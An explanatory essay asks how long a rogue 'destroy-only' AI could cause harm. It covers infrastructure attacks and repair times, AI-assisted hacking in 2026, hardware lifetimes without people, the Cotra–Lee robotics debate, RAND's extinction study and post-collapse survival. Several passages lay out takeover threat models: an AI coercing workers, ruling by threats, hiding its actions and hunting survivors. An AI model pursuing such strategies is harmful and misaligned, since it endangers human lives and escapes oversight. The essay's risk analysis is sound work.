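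Unlike an AI that can only destroy, Russia knows how to run the Ukrainian power system it has been attacking, since both countries inherited much of their power system from the Soviet Union. This knowledge has been of limited use. Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. The plant accounted for about six gigawatts of Ukraine's lost capacity, but its reactors supplied no electricity to either side between September 2022 and the end of 2025.

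More than three years of bombing by Russia, a large industrial power, did far more lasting damage to Ukraine than any network attack has done. It made life miserable for millions of people but didn't cause Ukrainian society to collapse. An AI without missiles would have to do comparable damage in many countries, either through networks or by taking control of someone else's weapons.

### More attacks and longer outages

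Whether attacks like these add up to a lasting loss depends on how often they happen and how long each repair takes. Engineers use a simple rule, known as Little's law, for the average number of things out of service at any time:

N = λ × T

Here λ is the number that fail each day and T is the average number of days each stays broken. The table applies the rule to an imaginary grid with 1,000 substations.

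| Average repair time | Out of service with one attack a day | Out of service with ten attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 days | 10 | 100 |
| 2 years | 730 | all 1,000, after about 100 days |

If each repair takes two years, even one attack a day eventually shuts down most of the grid. If crews can restore a substation in six hours, the grid can survive ten times as many attacks with little trouble. The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 fit the six-hour case, while a power station hit by missiles may be closer to the two-year case.

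More frequent attacks can also make each outage longer, because a crew can only be in one place at a time. Suppose crews can restore 50 sites a day. If an attacker disables 40 a day, they keep up. If it disables 60, the backlog grows by ten sites a day and reaches 300 after a month. Each repair still takes as long as before, but customers wait days for it to start. An AI that could disable sites faster than crews could restore them could therefore cause long outages without learning to do any new kind of damage.

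### What AI has changed so far

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about how easily AI can break into systems and how often attackers use it, with much less about how long the damage lasts.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not tell whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice, because Anthropic's programme to secure important software had also sharply increased spending on the search. Sceptics quoted in the review noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its release.

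Newer models have gone further. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network without planting a way in, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop models from hacking. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got all the way through the network in each of twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. Before April, no publicly released model had got all the way through AISI's previous, easier one. But nobody was defending the network, and AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live one. An attacker would need to keep its access, or regain it repeatedly, to keep systems down despite repairs.

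In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in real-world attacks that use AI agents (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The NCSC found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than those by human hackers working without such tools (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks exploited known weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. They were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that this might change. Some caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

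On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure organisations around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the warning concerns break-ins and stolen data rather than blackouts. Several US agencies had computer outages in the preceding weeks, but officials blamed technical faults for most of them. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI did not say how many incidents there had been (ThreatRoundup, *FBI*, 2026). The FBI has described a rise in the rate of attacks (λ in Little's law), but it has not reported that victims now take longer to recover.

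AI also helps people fix weaknesses before anyone attacks them. The developers of Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month, according to a speech by the head of the NCSC (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Such fixes could eventually leave fewer flaws for an attacking AI to find. For now, the NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more than defenders, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

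Most of these attacks are on office computers. A grid or a water system also has industrial controllers, small computers that operate valves, switches and motors. In August several US agencies warned that hackers were using AI against one widely used make of controller (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). In October the consultancy Booz Allen published tests of AI agents on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. The agents had not seen the systems before, but they achieved every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical machinery within minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

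Researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an attack on one model of industrial controller to work on another. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars, and left the controller permanently unusable. That would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to operate the machinery, but it might satisfy one who only wanted to stop it, because the owner would have to find and install a new controller instead of restarting the old one. A botched attack can therefore do longer-lasting damage, at least when replacements are scarce.

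The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). It also thinks AI is unlikely to change what attackers want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Its forecasts are about people who use AI as a tool, most of whom want money or secrets. They have little reason to cause irreparable damage, so a record of their attacks may understate what an AI with other goals could do.

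### When damage would outlast repair

The surest way to cause a long outage is to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers. Manufacturers build them to order, and in 2024 an advisory council to the US president reported waiting times of 80 to 210 weeks. Suppose a country has 1,000 of them and 50 spares, and can buy 100 more a year. If an attack destroyed 300, the spares would replace 50, and buying the other 250 would take two and a half years. It would take longer if neighbouring countries had also lost transformers and were competing for new ones, and production would stop if the transformer factories had no electricity.

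Network attacks can destroy heavy machinery in principle. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending it commands from a computer. Destroying hundreds of transformers this way would be much harder, because sites differ and many have protective devices that an attacker cannot reach through a network. No known attack has come close to damage on that scale, but the failed attempt near Kyiv in 2016 suggests that some attackers have tried to destroy equipment on a small scale.

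Repeated attacks could also keep a grid down without destroying much, but the attacker would have to keep finding ways in after people had started disconnecting equipment and operating it by hand, as the Ukrainians did. An AI would also have to avoid cutting off its own electricity.

Losing the crews would be worse than either. Every quick recovery described here depended on people who knew the equipment and could travel to it. If a pandemic killed many of them or kept them at home, a fault that once took six hours to fix might take weeks, and faults unrelated to any attack would also pile up.

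Agencies could settle part of the dispute by publishing how long each victim of an AI-assisted attack took to restore service and how much equipment it had to replace. If recovery times stayed at hours or days while attacks multiplied, that would support Gartzke's view. A steady rise in recovery times would be evidence against it, particularly at organisations with good backups and enough staff.

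Exercises could test the more extreme cases. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had engineers restart a blacked-out grid on an island off Long Island while hackers kept attacking it. Organizers could run a similar exercise for several weeks, pitting today's AI agents against working crews and gradually taking away the crews' telephones, spare parts and some of their colleagues. Governments could also count how many spare transformers they have and how many substations staff can still operate by hand.

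## How long machines could run without people

If an attack killed everyone, there would be no crews to restore power, as there were in Ukraine. An AI could then run only as long as its equipment worked without maintenance, plus any time it gained by maintaining some of it itself. Most grids would probably fail within about a day. Many computer chips would last for years if they had power, but eventually the AI would need machines that could make new ones.

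### Hours to weeks: electricity

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, from the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, gives a detailed estimate by a power engineer, Una. Una assumes that the people who run North America's power stations disappear within a few hours.

| Type of station | Likely running time without people | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Unanswered alarms, or no coal reaching the burners |
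| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline, or a fault |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault, or a step that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

Coal power stations need the most attention. At most of them, bulldozers push coal onto a conveyor that fills silos above the burners. Full silos hold enough coal for roughly 8 to 24 hours. An alarm needs an operator's response every one to three hours on average.

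The grid as a whole would fail sooner than many of its stations, because each station that stops disturbs the others. Una expects scattered blackouts after four to six hours and a blackout across most of the United States and Canada within 24 hours. In August 2003, a cascade of faults shut down more than 265 North American power plants within hours, even though operators were working to contain it. In western New York, operators kept running an island of nearly 6,000 megawatts that would not have formed without them, and they later used it to restart the rest.

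National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also estimates that fossil-fuel stations would run for at most 24 hours without people. Both estimates are informed guesses, and Una's is old. Coal produced about half of US electricity when Una wrote but produces far less now. Wind and solar farms don't need fuel deliveries, but many shut down when the grid around them does.

Una's figures assume an empty control room, but an AI might be able to do some of that work over a network. Una also describes how human operators with enough warning could split the grid into islands, cut off areas that no longer mattered and silence unimportant alarms. Hydroelectric stations could then run until an essential part wore out, and nuclear stations for perhaps a year before they needed refuelling. Coal stations could stretch their stocks to six months or more at reduced output. But these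 operators can drive bulldozers and replace valves. An AI without robots could do neither, so it would lose each coal station when its silos emptied, and the other stations at the first fault that needed physical repair.

A data centre's own backup supply would not add much time. Practical Engineering (2022), an engineering education site, estimates that on-site generators have somewhat more than 24 to 48 hours of fuel. National Geographic, writing about emergency diesel generators in general, reports that 40% fail and that most would stop within a day or two if nobody refilled the tanks and checked the oil. A data centre with its own gas turbines would still depend on the pipeline.

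Solar power removes the fuel problem but takes up a lot of space. Suppose a data-centre chip needs one kilowatt, including its share of the server and the cooling, and solar panels average a fifth of their rated output. Each chip that runs day and night then needs five kilowatts of panels, about as many as fit on the roof of a house, and batteries for the night. One roof could power the equivalent of one worker for Byrnes's AI, which needs about one chip to match a person. A copy of the 1,000-chip model in Shulman's example would need a thousand roofs, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 500 megawatts of panels. An AI that hadn't arranged for panels and batteries before the grid failed would have a day or two to do so.

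### Months to years: chips

If the power stayed on, some chips would fail within hours, but only a few at a time. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 59% to the GPUs. At that rate, ten GPUs would together have about one such problem a year.

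Meta has more recently reported a lower rate of interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The rate in the Llama 3 log was nearly four, if each server held eight GPUs. But newer chips are not more reliable in every way. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory.

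Training makes the hardware look more fragile than it is. All the GPUs in a training job usually have to work at the same time, so one failure can stop the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take ten minutes to restart, making progress only 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by letting most of the GPUs carry on while the affected group restarted. An AI that only ran finished copies of itself would be less affected, because a fault would stop one copy and leave the others running.

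Restarting the software often fixes a failure. *Leto* reports that restarts resolved 23% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of a smaller system with 256 GPUs. For a rough estimate of how quickly an untended data centre would decay, suppose that servers fail at Meta's recent rate and that every failure a restart cannot fix disables a server for good. After a year, about 52% of the servers would still work if restarts fixed 23% of failures, and about 80% if they fixed 73%. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. Without repairs, those rates would leave between 54% and 78% of the equipment working after a year, which is a similar range.

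The network would probably outlast the servers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that each month at Alibaba, about 0.05% of the switches that connect racks of servers crash or have a critical error, and a similar share of the links to them fail.

A broken server may still contain several good chips, so the chips should last longer than these figures imply. The data scientist David Bader, quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), says about 9% of GPUs fail in a year, compared with around 5% of ordinary processors.

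### Whether chips last for years or decades

AI Impacts, arguing that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI, gives GPUs a lifetime of five to seven years. Byrnes, who thinks an AI could rebuild from salvage, says GPUs reportedly last for decades. Experts who spoke to CNN expected AI chips to be useful for training for only 18 months to three years, and for lighter work for several years after that.

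Some of this disagreement is about how long chips stay profitable. A company may replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity. The investor Michael Burry has accused technology companies of overstating their profits by overestimating how long their chips will stay useful (Fortune, 2025). An AI with no competitors wouldn't need to replace outdated chips that still worked.

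The evidence on physical lifetimes favours the longer estimates. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the popular claim that AI GPUs last at most three years to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google employee. He counters it with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full use, and a claim in February 2026 by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. His best data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In the best-cooled part of each cabinet, more than 95% of the GPUs survived for three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions within that part still worked, compared with just over 60% in the warmest.

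However, people kept Titan running. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of rework on Titan's 18,688 GPUs in nearly seven years. Fewer GPUs might have survived without those repairs.

The following table shows how many chips would be left at different failure rates, assuming that each rate stays constant and nobody replaces anything.

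| Failure rate | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year (close to Titan's best-cooled GPUs) | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 9% a year (Bader's figure) | 62% | 39% | 6% |
| 2% a month (IBM's lower figure) | 30% | 9% | less than 0.1% |

If 9% of working chips fail each year, half are gone within about seven years, which is close to the lifetime AI Impacts gives. But 6% last for 30 years, which would leave six million of 100 million salvaged chips. So AI Impacts could be right about a typical chip and Byrnes could be right that an AI would have chips for decades. Old chips may fail faster than new ones, though, in which case the last column is too optimistic.

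An AI could make its supply of chips last much longer by leaving most of them switched off. If it needed 1,000 running at a time and 9% of those failed each year, it would use up 90 a year. A stock of 9,000 spares would last a century if they did not decay on the shelf. The number of chips the AI has relative to its needs therefore matters more than how long any one chip lasts.

Someone would still have to install the spares and replace the fans, pumps and power supplies around them. Some faults are also hard to find. Salpekar and colleagues describe 37 interruptions that involved invalid results or silent data corruption, in which a machine produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. They traced these to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly become enormous. An AI running on such a server might make worse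 decisions without detecting the cause.

A few robots that could swap parts and clean solar panels might keep a small AI running for decades if it had a large stock of spare parts, but it could not replenish that stock.

### Beyond that: making new chips

In her January 2026 post, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems that, together with their chips, factories, power supplies and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that relies on salvage does not meet this definition.

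In Cotra's account, such a population would first have to keep its existing hardware running. It could make more copies for a while by shrinking its models to fit more of them on the same chips, but it would eventually need new hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers, and build the data centres and power stations for the finished chips. The AIs would also have to find substitutes when materials ran short and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

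The definition depends on both what people have built and what AI could do in principle. An AI might have the knowledge to build a power station, but if people were still doing that work when they died, it might not get enough robots into place in time. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between knowledge and use to last long. She thinks companies would automate chip production within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do it.

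Yamakawa's earlier estimate, in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), was far longer. He lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to the supply of spare parts, and concludes that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at the technology levels of the time. He also thinks human help could speed this up considerably. The century figure is weak evidence, because he got his difficulty ratings from language models, using a scale whose top level meant a problem might take over a century. His point about human help is more useful, since an AI that killed people early would lose that help.

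### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. In Cotra and Lee, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's caution comes largely from reporting on robots that took longer than he expected. Six years before the debate, he wrote about a simple wheeled robot that delivered lunches along sidewalks at four miles an hour. It worked well and seemed to need no major breakthroughs. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not widespread, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins are part of the reason. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99% of situations a decade ago, and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

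Lee and Cotra disagree about whether robots most need better bodies or better AI. Lee emphasises the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't even have the sensors to record the touch data a robot would need to learn from. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is more likely the robots' intelligence, as it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robot bodies much more useful.

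Some recent evidence supports her. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he had expected tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did them with cameras alone, after being trained on more demonstrations. Lee also concedes that clumsy hands would matter less if robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

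Durability is the stronger part of Lee's case. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. He suggests that steel and plastic may never match living tissue, which heals itself. He compares this to flight, where engineers can build aeroplanes but not a mechanical bird that can land on a branch and is as efficient as a real one. Cotra replies that very capable AI might skip conventional robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts this is possible but thinks it could take decades.

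Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with all the necessary abilities and a fleet of 100 million or a billion. When Cotra asks whether he would extrapolate if robots clearly had good enough bodies and production was doubling every year, Lee says such growth is predictable once it starts, but that the cost of repairs might prevent it. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, and none of the robots wore out, the total would reach ten million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. Cotra's ten-year forecast is therefore easier to defend if an AI economy could manage with ten million robots, or if production grew faster than in this example.

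The last obstacle they discuss is tacit knowledge. Cotra expects companies to train AI to do the work of Lee's missing chip workers. Cotra also thinks AI will get better at learning unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments, though it might do a job badly at first and then improve by trial and error. Lee answers that chip plants have probably automated most of their routine work already. The people who remain are there partly because machines break, and their expertise is hard to write down.

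Collier asks about the thousands of other components that chipmaking depends on, since companies have less reason to train AI for each of those jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do them. That would be difficult, because chipmaking partly consists of steps that must all succeed, so an AI that had mastered 99% of the necessary jobs could still be unable to make a chip. While people are alive, the AI can pay them to do the remaining 1%. If it had killed them, it would have to learn those jobs before its existing chips ran out, and each failed experiment might damage equipment that it could not replace.

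Under either forecast, an AI able to do enormous damage could exist well before a self-sufficient one. If a destructive AI appeared tomorrow, it would depend on people for perhaps a decade under Cotra's forecast and half a century under Lee's.

### People with earpieces

Cotra also asks about a weaker milestone, in which an AI still needs people but directs them through cameras and earpieces, so the workers need no specialist training. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

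Cotra says that thousands of people might be enough, but she assumes that millions of robots would do most of the physical work. The people would do the remaining work, as workers in a highly automated factory still carry parts between machines. Lee first guesses tens of millions of people but later says he does not know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions. He points out that even if a robot could do 99% of the work at a Chilean mine, somebody would still have to be there to do the rest.

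The number of people a destroy-only AI needs affects whether it could obtain enough labour by threats. Cotra points out that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could sustain it. If it needs tens of millions, as she guesses it does today, it needs something closer to the cooperation of a whole country. Instructing workers through earpieces would solve much of the tacit knowledge problem only if the AI had that knowledge itself.

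Such workers could also help an AI replace them. Cotra told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI will probably surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. She thinks it could then use human labour to build robots, which within perhaps a year or two could run and repair the chip factories and gather the raw materials.

### Robots in late 2026

Robots can now do some useful factory work. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long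 the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

The model's results on other tasks vary widely. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Its predecessor never managed the lid or the dustpan, so progress is fast. DeepMind had released that generation of models only in July (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Taking things apart is also easier for robots than putting them together. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that one robot could unscrew a light bulb in 92% of attempts but install one in only 36%.

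General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, now tests them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control each joint directly, but do much better when they supervise a separate program that can already move the robot.

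Maintaining a power station is much harder than sorting brackets, which are light and predictable, and where a worker can correct a mistake. If replacing a pump takes 50 steps and a robot has a 96% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole job only about 13% of the time. If it noticed every failed step and could safely try again once, its chance would rise to about 92%. Being able to recognise and undo mistakes may therefore matter more than making slightly fewer of them, but some mistakes with steam or high voltage allow no second attempt.

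Robots would also be hard to train for rare repairs. The designer of the humanoid test says a person typically guides a robot through a task hundreds of times before it can do the task alone. That is practical for sorting brackets, which workers do every day. But a given turbine may fail in a particular way only once in 20 years, so a robot would have to work out the repair from manuals and general experience.

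### Signs that the gap is closing

Cotra would like somebody to map everything that keeps today's AI running and count the people involved. A steady fall in that number would be the most direct sign that AI was becoming less dependent on people. She and Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies build and how good the robots' hands become. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. If robotics improved quickly but factories still bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still doing the last few per cent of the work. Cotra would also count specialised machines if they were taking over more of the jobs.

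In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines could produce something in an industry, however slowly, with no people at all. No major industry has reached it, because output would fall to zero if people stopped work, however many machines the industry had. She warns that an industry could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since nobody would hand it over to machines that could barely run it.

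Companies could test how long their machines run without people. A data-centre operator could lock the doors for three months and let robots handle every repair, using only the parts already inside. An energy company could do the same at a small power station, with engineers outside who would step in only to prevent an accident. The operators should record how long the equipment ran, what stopped it, and how many of the robots' breakdowns other robots repaired.

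Restarting equipment would be a harder test than keeping it running, because it requires skills that workers seldom use. Engineers could shut down a small chip production line, change some of its settings, and ask an AI with robots to get it working again without help from anyone who had worked there. If the AI succeeded, they could repeat the test at the plants that make the line's wafers and the workshops that make its machines.

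## Whether humanity would survive and recover

Any people who survived a destroy-only AI's attack would be trying to feed themselves and rebuild while its machines wore out. If nobody survived, it would not matter to humanity how soon the AI broke down. Millions of survivors could outlast it, but they might need generations to regain control over their future.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

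In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an engineer and a mathematician, examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change to kill everyone. Their hypothesis, which they tried to disprove, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they chose this approach because they doubted the value of forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 between zero and 10%.

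They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, it could not target everyone. The warheads could not contaminate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team took disease more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off when the pandemic began. The team could not determine whether an AI was likely to do this, but could not rule it out.

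Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND team called this a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute. So only the nuclear case clearly supports the hypothesis.

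### Why the AI would have to outlast society

Vermeer says that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep running without people to support it.

The last condition is needed because the people who run power stations live in cities, so they would die or flee long before a disease reached the most isolated villages. The AI would still have to find and kill those villagers, but the RAND team expected that the infrastructure an AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" by then. A destroy-only AI fails this condition by definition, unless it could finish the killing before its power ran out.

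This reasoning fits disease better than it fits the gases, because once enough gas was in the air, the planet would keep warming whether or not the AI was still running. A destroy-only AI would have trouble earlier, when producing the gas. It would need a large chemical industry to work for it, probably for years, without anyone understanding why, and it could not bring that about by destroying things.

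Humanity could also go extinct after the AI had stopped attacking. The RAND team warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the attack. An AI's failure to kill everyone is therefore reassuring only if the survivors can support themselves and grow in number.

### Control first and extinction later

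One objection, published in a reply the following month, is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might likewise show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and use propaganda or hired workers to help. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to cause extinction by any means, however many people had survived the takeover.

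The reply also complained that the RAND team didn't explain why a very intelligent AI would limit itself to three threats. One reader answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should describe a strategy the team had missed. That request is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the argument about control, which holds for any threat frightening enough to make people give up.

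Rotterdam is a poor model for an AI that can only destroy, however. Germany had an army to occupy the Netherlands and an economy to supply that army. A destroy-only AI would have neither. It would depend on the people it had subdued for electricity and repairs, so it could take its time only as long as they kept it running.

Suppose the AI rules by threats, and each year there is a 5% chance that people find a way to switch it off. It would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, by which time Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist. Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, and the AI would have only an 8% chance of lasting that long. The reply to RAND is therefore much more worrying if Cotra is right about robots. Both forecasts also assume that people keep developing the machines, which they might stop doing if they knew what the machines were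 for.

If the AI had to wreck the economy to gain control, it would have far less time. It could not threaten villages it could no longer reach, and without robots it might stop running within days. People who survived that long would be safe from the AI, but they could still starve.

### How many survivors would be enough

In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered three catastrophes, assuming a world population of eight billion.

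| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. That is far above the 100 to 1,000 people she considers enough to maintain genetic diversity, because small groups could also die out from bad harvests, storms or disease.

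Survivors would at first live on the goods left in shops and warehouses. Rodriguez calls this time the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. The goods would support billions of people for only several months to a year, and she expects violent competition for them. Hundreds of millions of people or fewer might live on them for up to a decade or more. If only 800,000 people survived, the food would spoil before they could eat it all.

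Many people would not know how to live without shops. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they did not know the hunting techniques that Inuit used to live there. She then searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that such expeditions had lacked, and found almost all of it or a close substitute. This is weak evidence, because reading about hunting seals is much easier than doing it. Her stronger argument is that between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Even if only a small share could carry on, tens of millions would not have to learn anything new.

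Distance would also protect survivors. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 800,000 survivors there would be only 80 groups, and the chance would rise to about 45%.

Rodriguez warns that these calculations understate the danger if the groups' fates are linked. An AI that was still running could link them by hunting down survivors. If it had a 10% chance of hunting down every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 10%, however many groups there were. Her estimates therefore apply best to an AI that stops running soon after its attack.

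Her estimates are also rough. She spent five to ten hours on whether people could survive without modern food, water and power, and one or two hours on violence after the collapse. She says her estimates of leftover supplies rest on particularly poor sources. But her conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures, because a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would still leave eight million alive, 100 times the upper end of the range where she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not.

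### Growing food without industry

Farming would continue after a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, but with much smaller harvests. Researchers have modelled the effect on maize, rice, soybean and wheat, using a global map of yields divided into squares about nine kilometres wide at the equator. They fitted a statistical model relating those yields to temperature, moisture, soil, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery use, then used it to estimate yields without the industrial inputs.

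In the first year, farmers would still have some fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. If they rationed these, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% below normal, and some regions could lose as much as 75%. Europe, the Americas and parts of India, China and Indonesia would have major losses, while most African countries would lose less.

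The model's estimates of yields without industry are based partly on places that already use few industrial inputs. Farmers there have hand tools and working animals, and practice using them. A farmer in Iowa who ran out of diesel would have none of these at first, so the early losses could be worse than the model predicts. Yields also measure only how much food is grown. Without lorries and trains, a region with a surplus might be unable to feed a city 500 kilometres away.

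How much a smaller harvest would affect each person depends on how many people are left to feed. If harvests fell by half and all eight billion people were still alive, each would have about half as much food as today. If half of them had died, each survivor would have about as much as today, provided that the survivors could still farm all the land. An attack that destroyed machines but killed few people directly could therefore cause a very large famine.

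People could eat a larger share of what they grew. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, a study on the website of the research group ALLFED, considers using less of the food people can eat for animal feed and biofuel, and wasting less of it. Farmers would also plant many more legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil, and use old wood from landfills for energy, phosphorus and potassium. The study concludes that such measures could feed everyone. If people also planted more land, fished from sailing ships and extracted calories from crop residues, they could produce several times as much food as they needed.

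That is an estimate of what is technically possible. People would have to agree on new crops and share food over long distances without working telephones or fuel supplies. Rodriguez cites a less hopeful estimate, that advanced subsistence farming could support at most about three billion people on a mostly vegetarian diet. If that is right, more than half of the present population could not be fed, but three billion is still far more than the species needs to survive.

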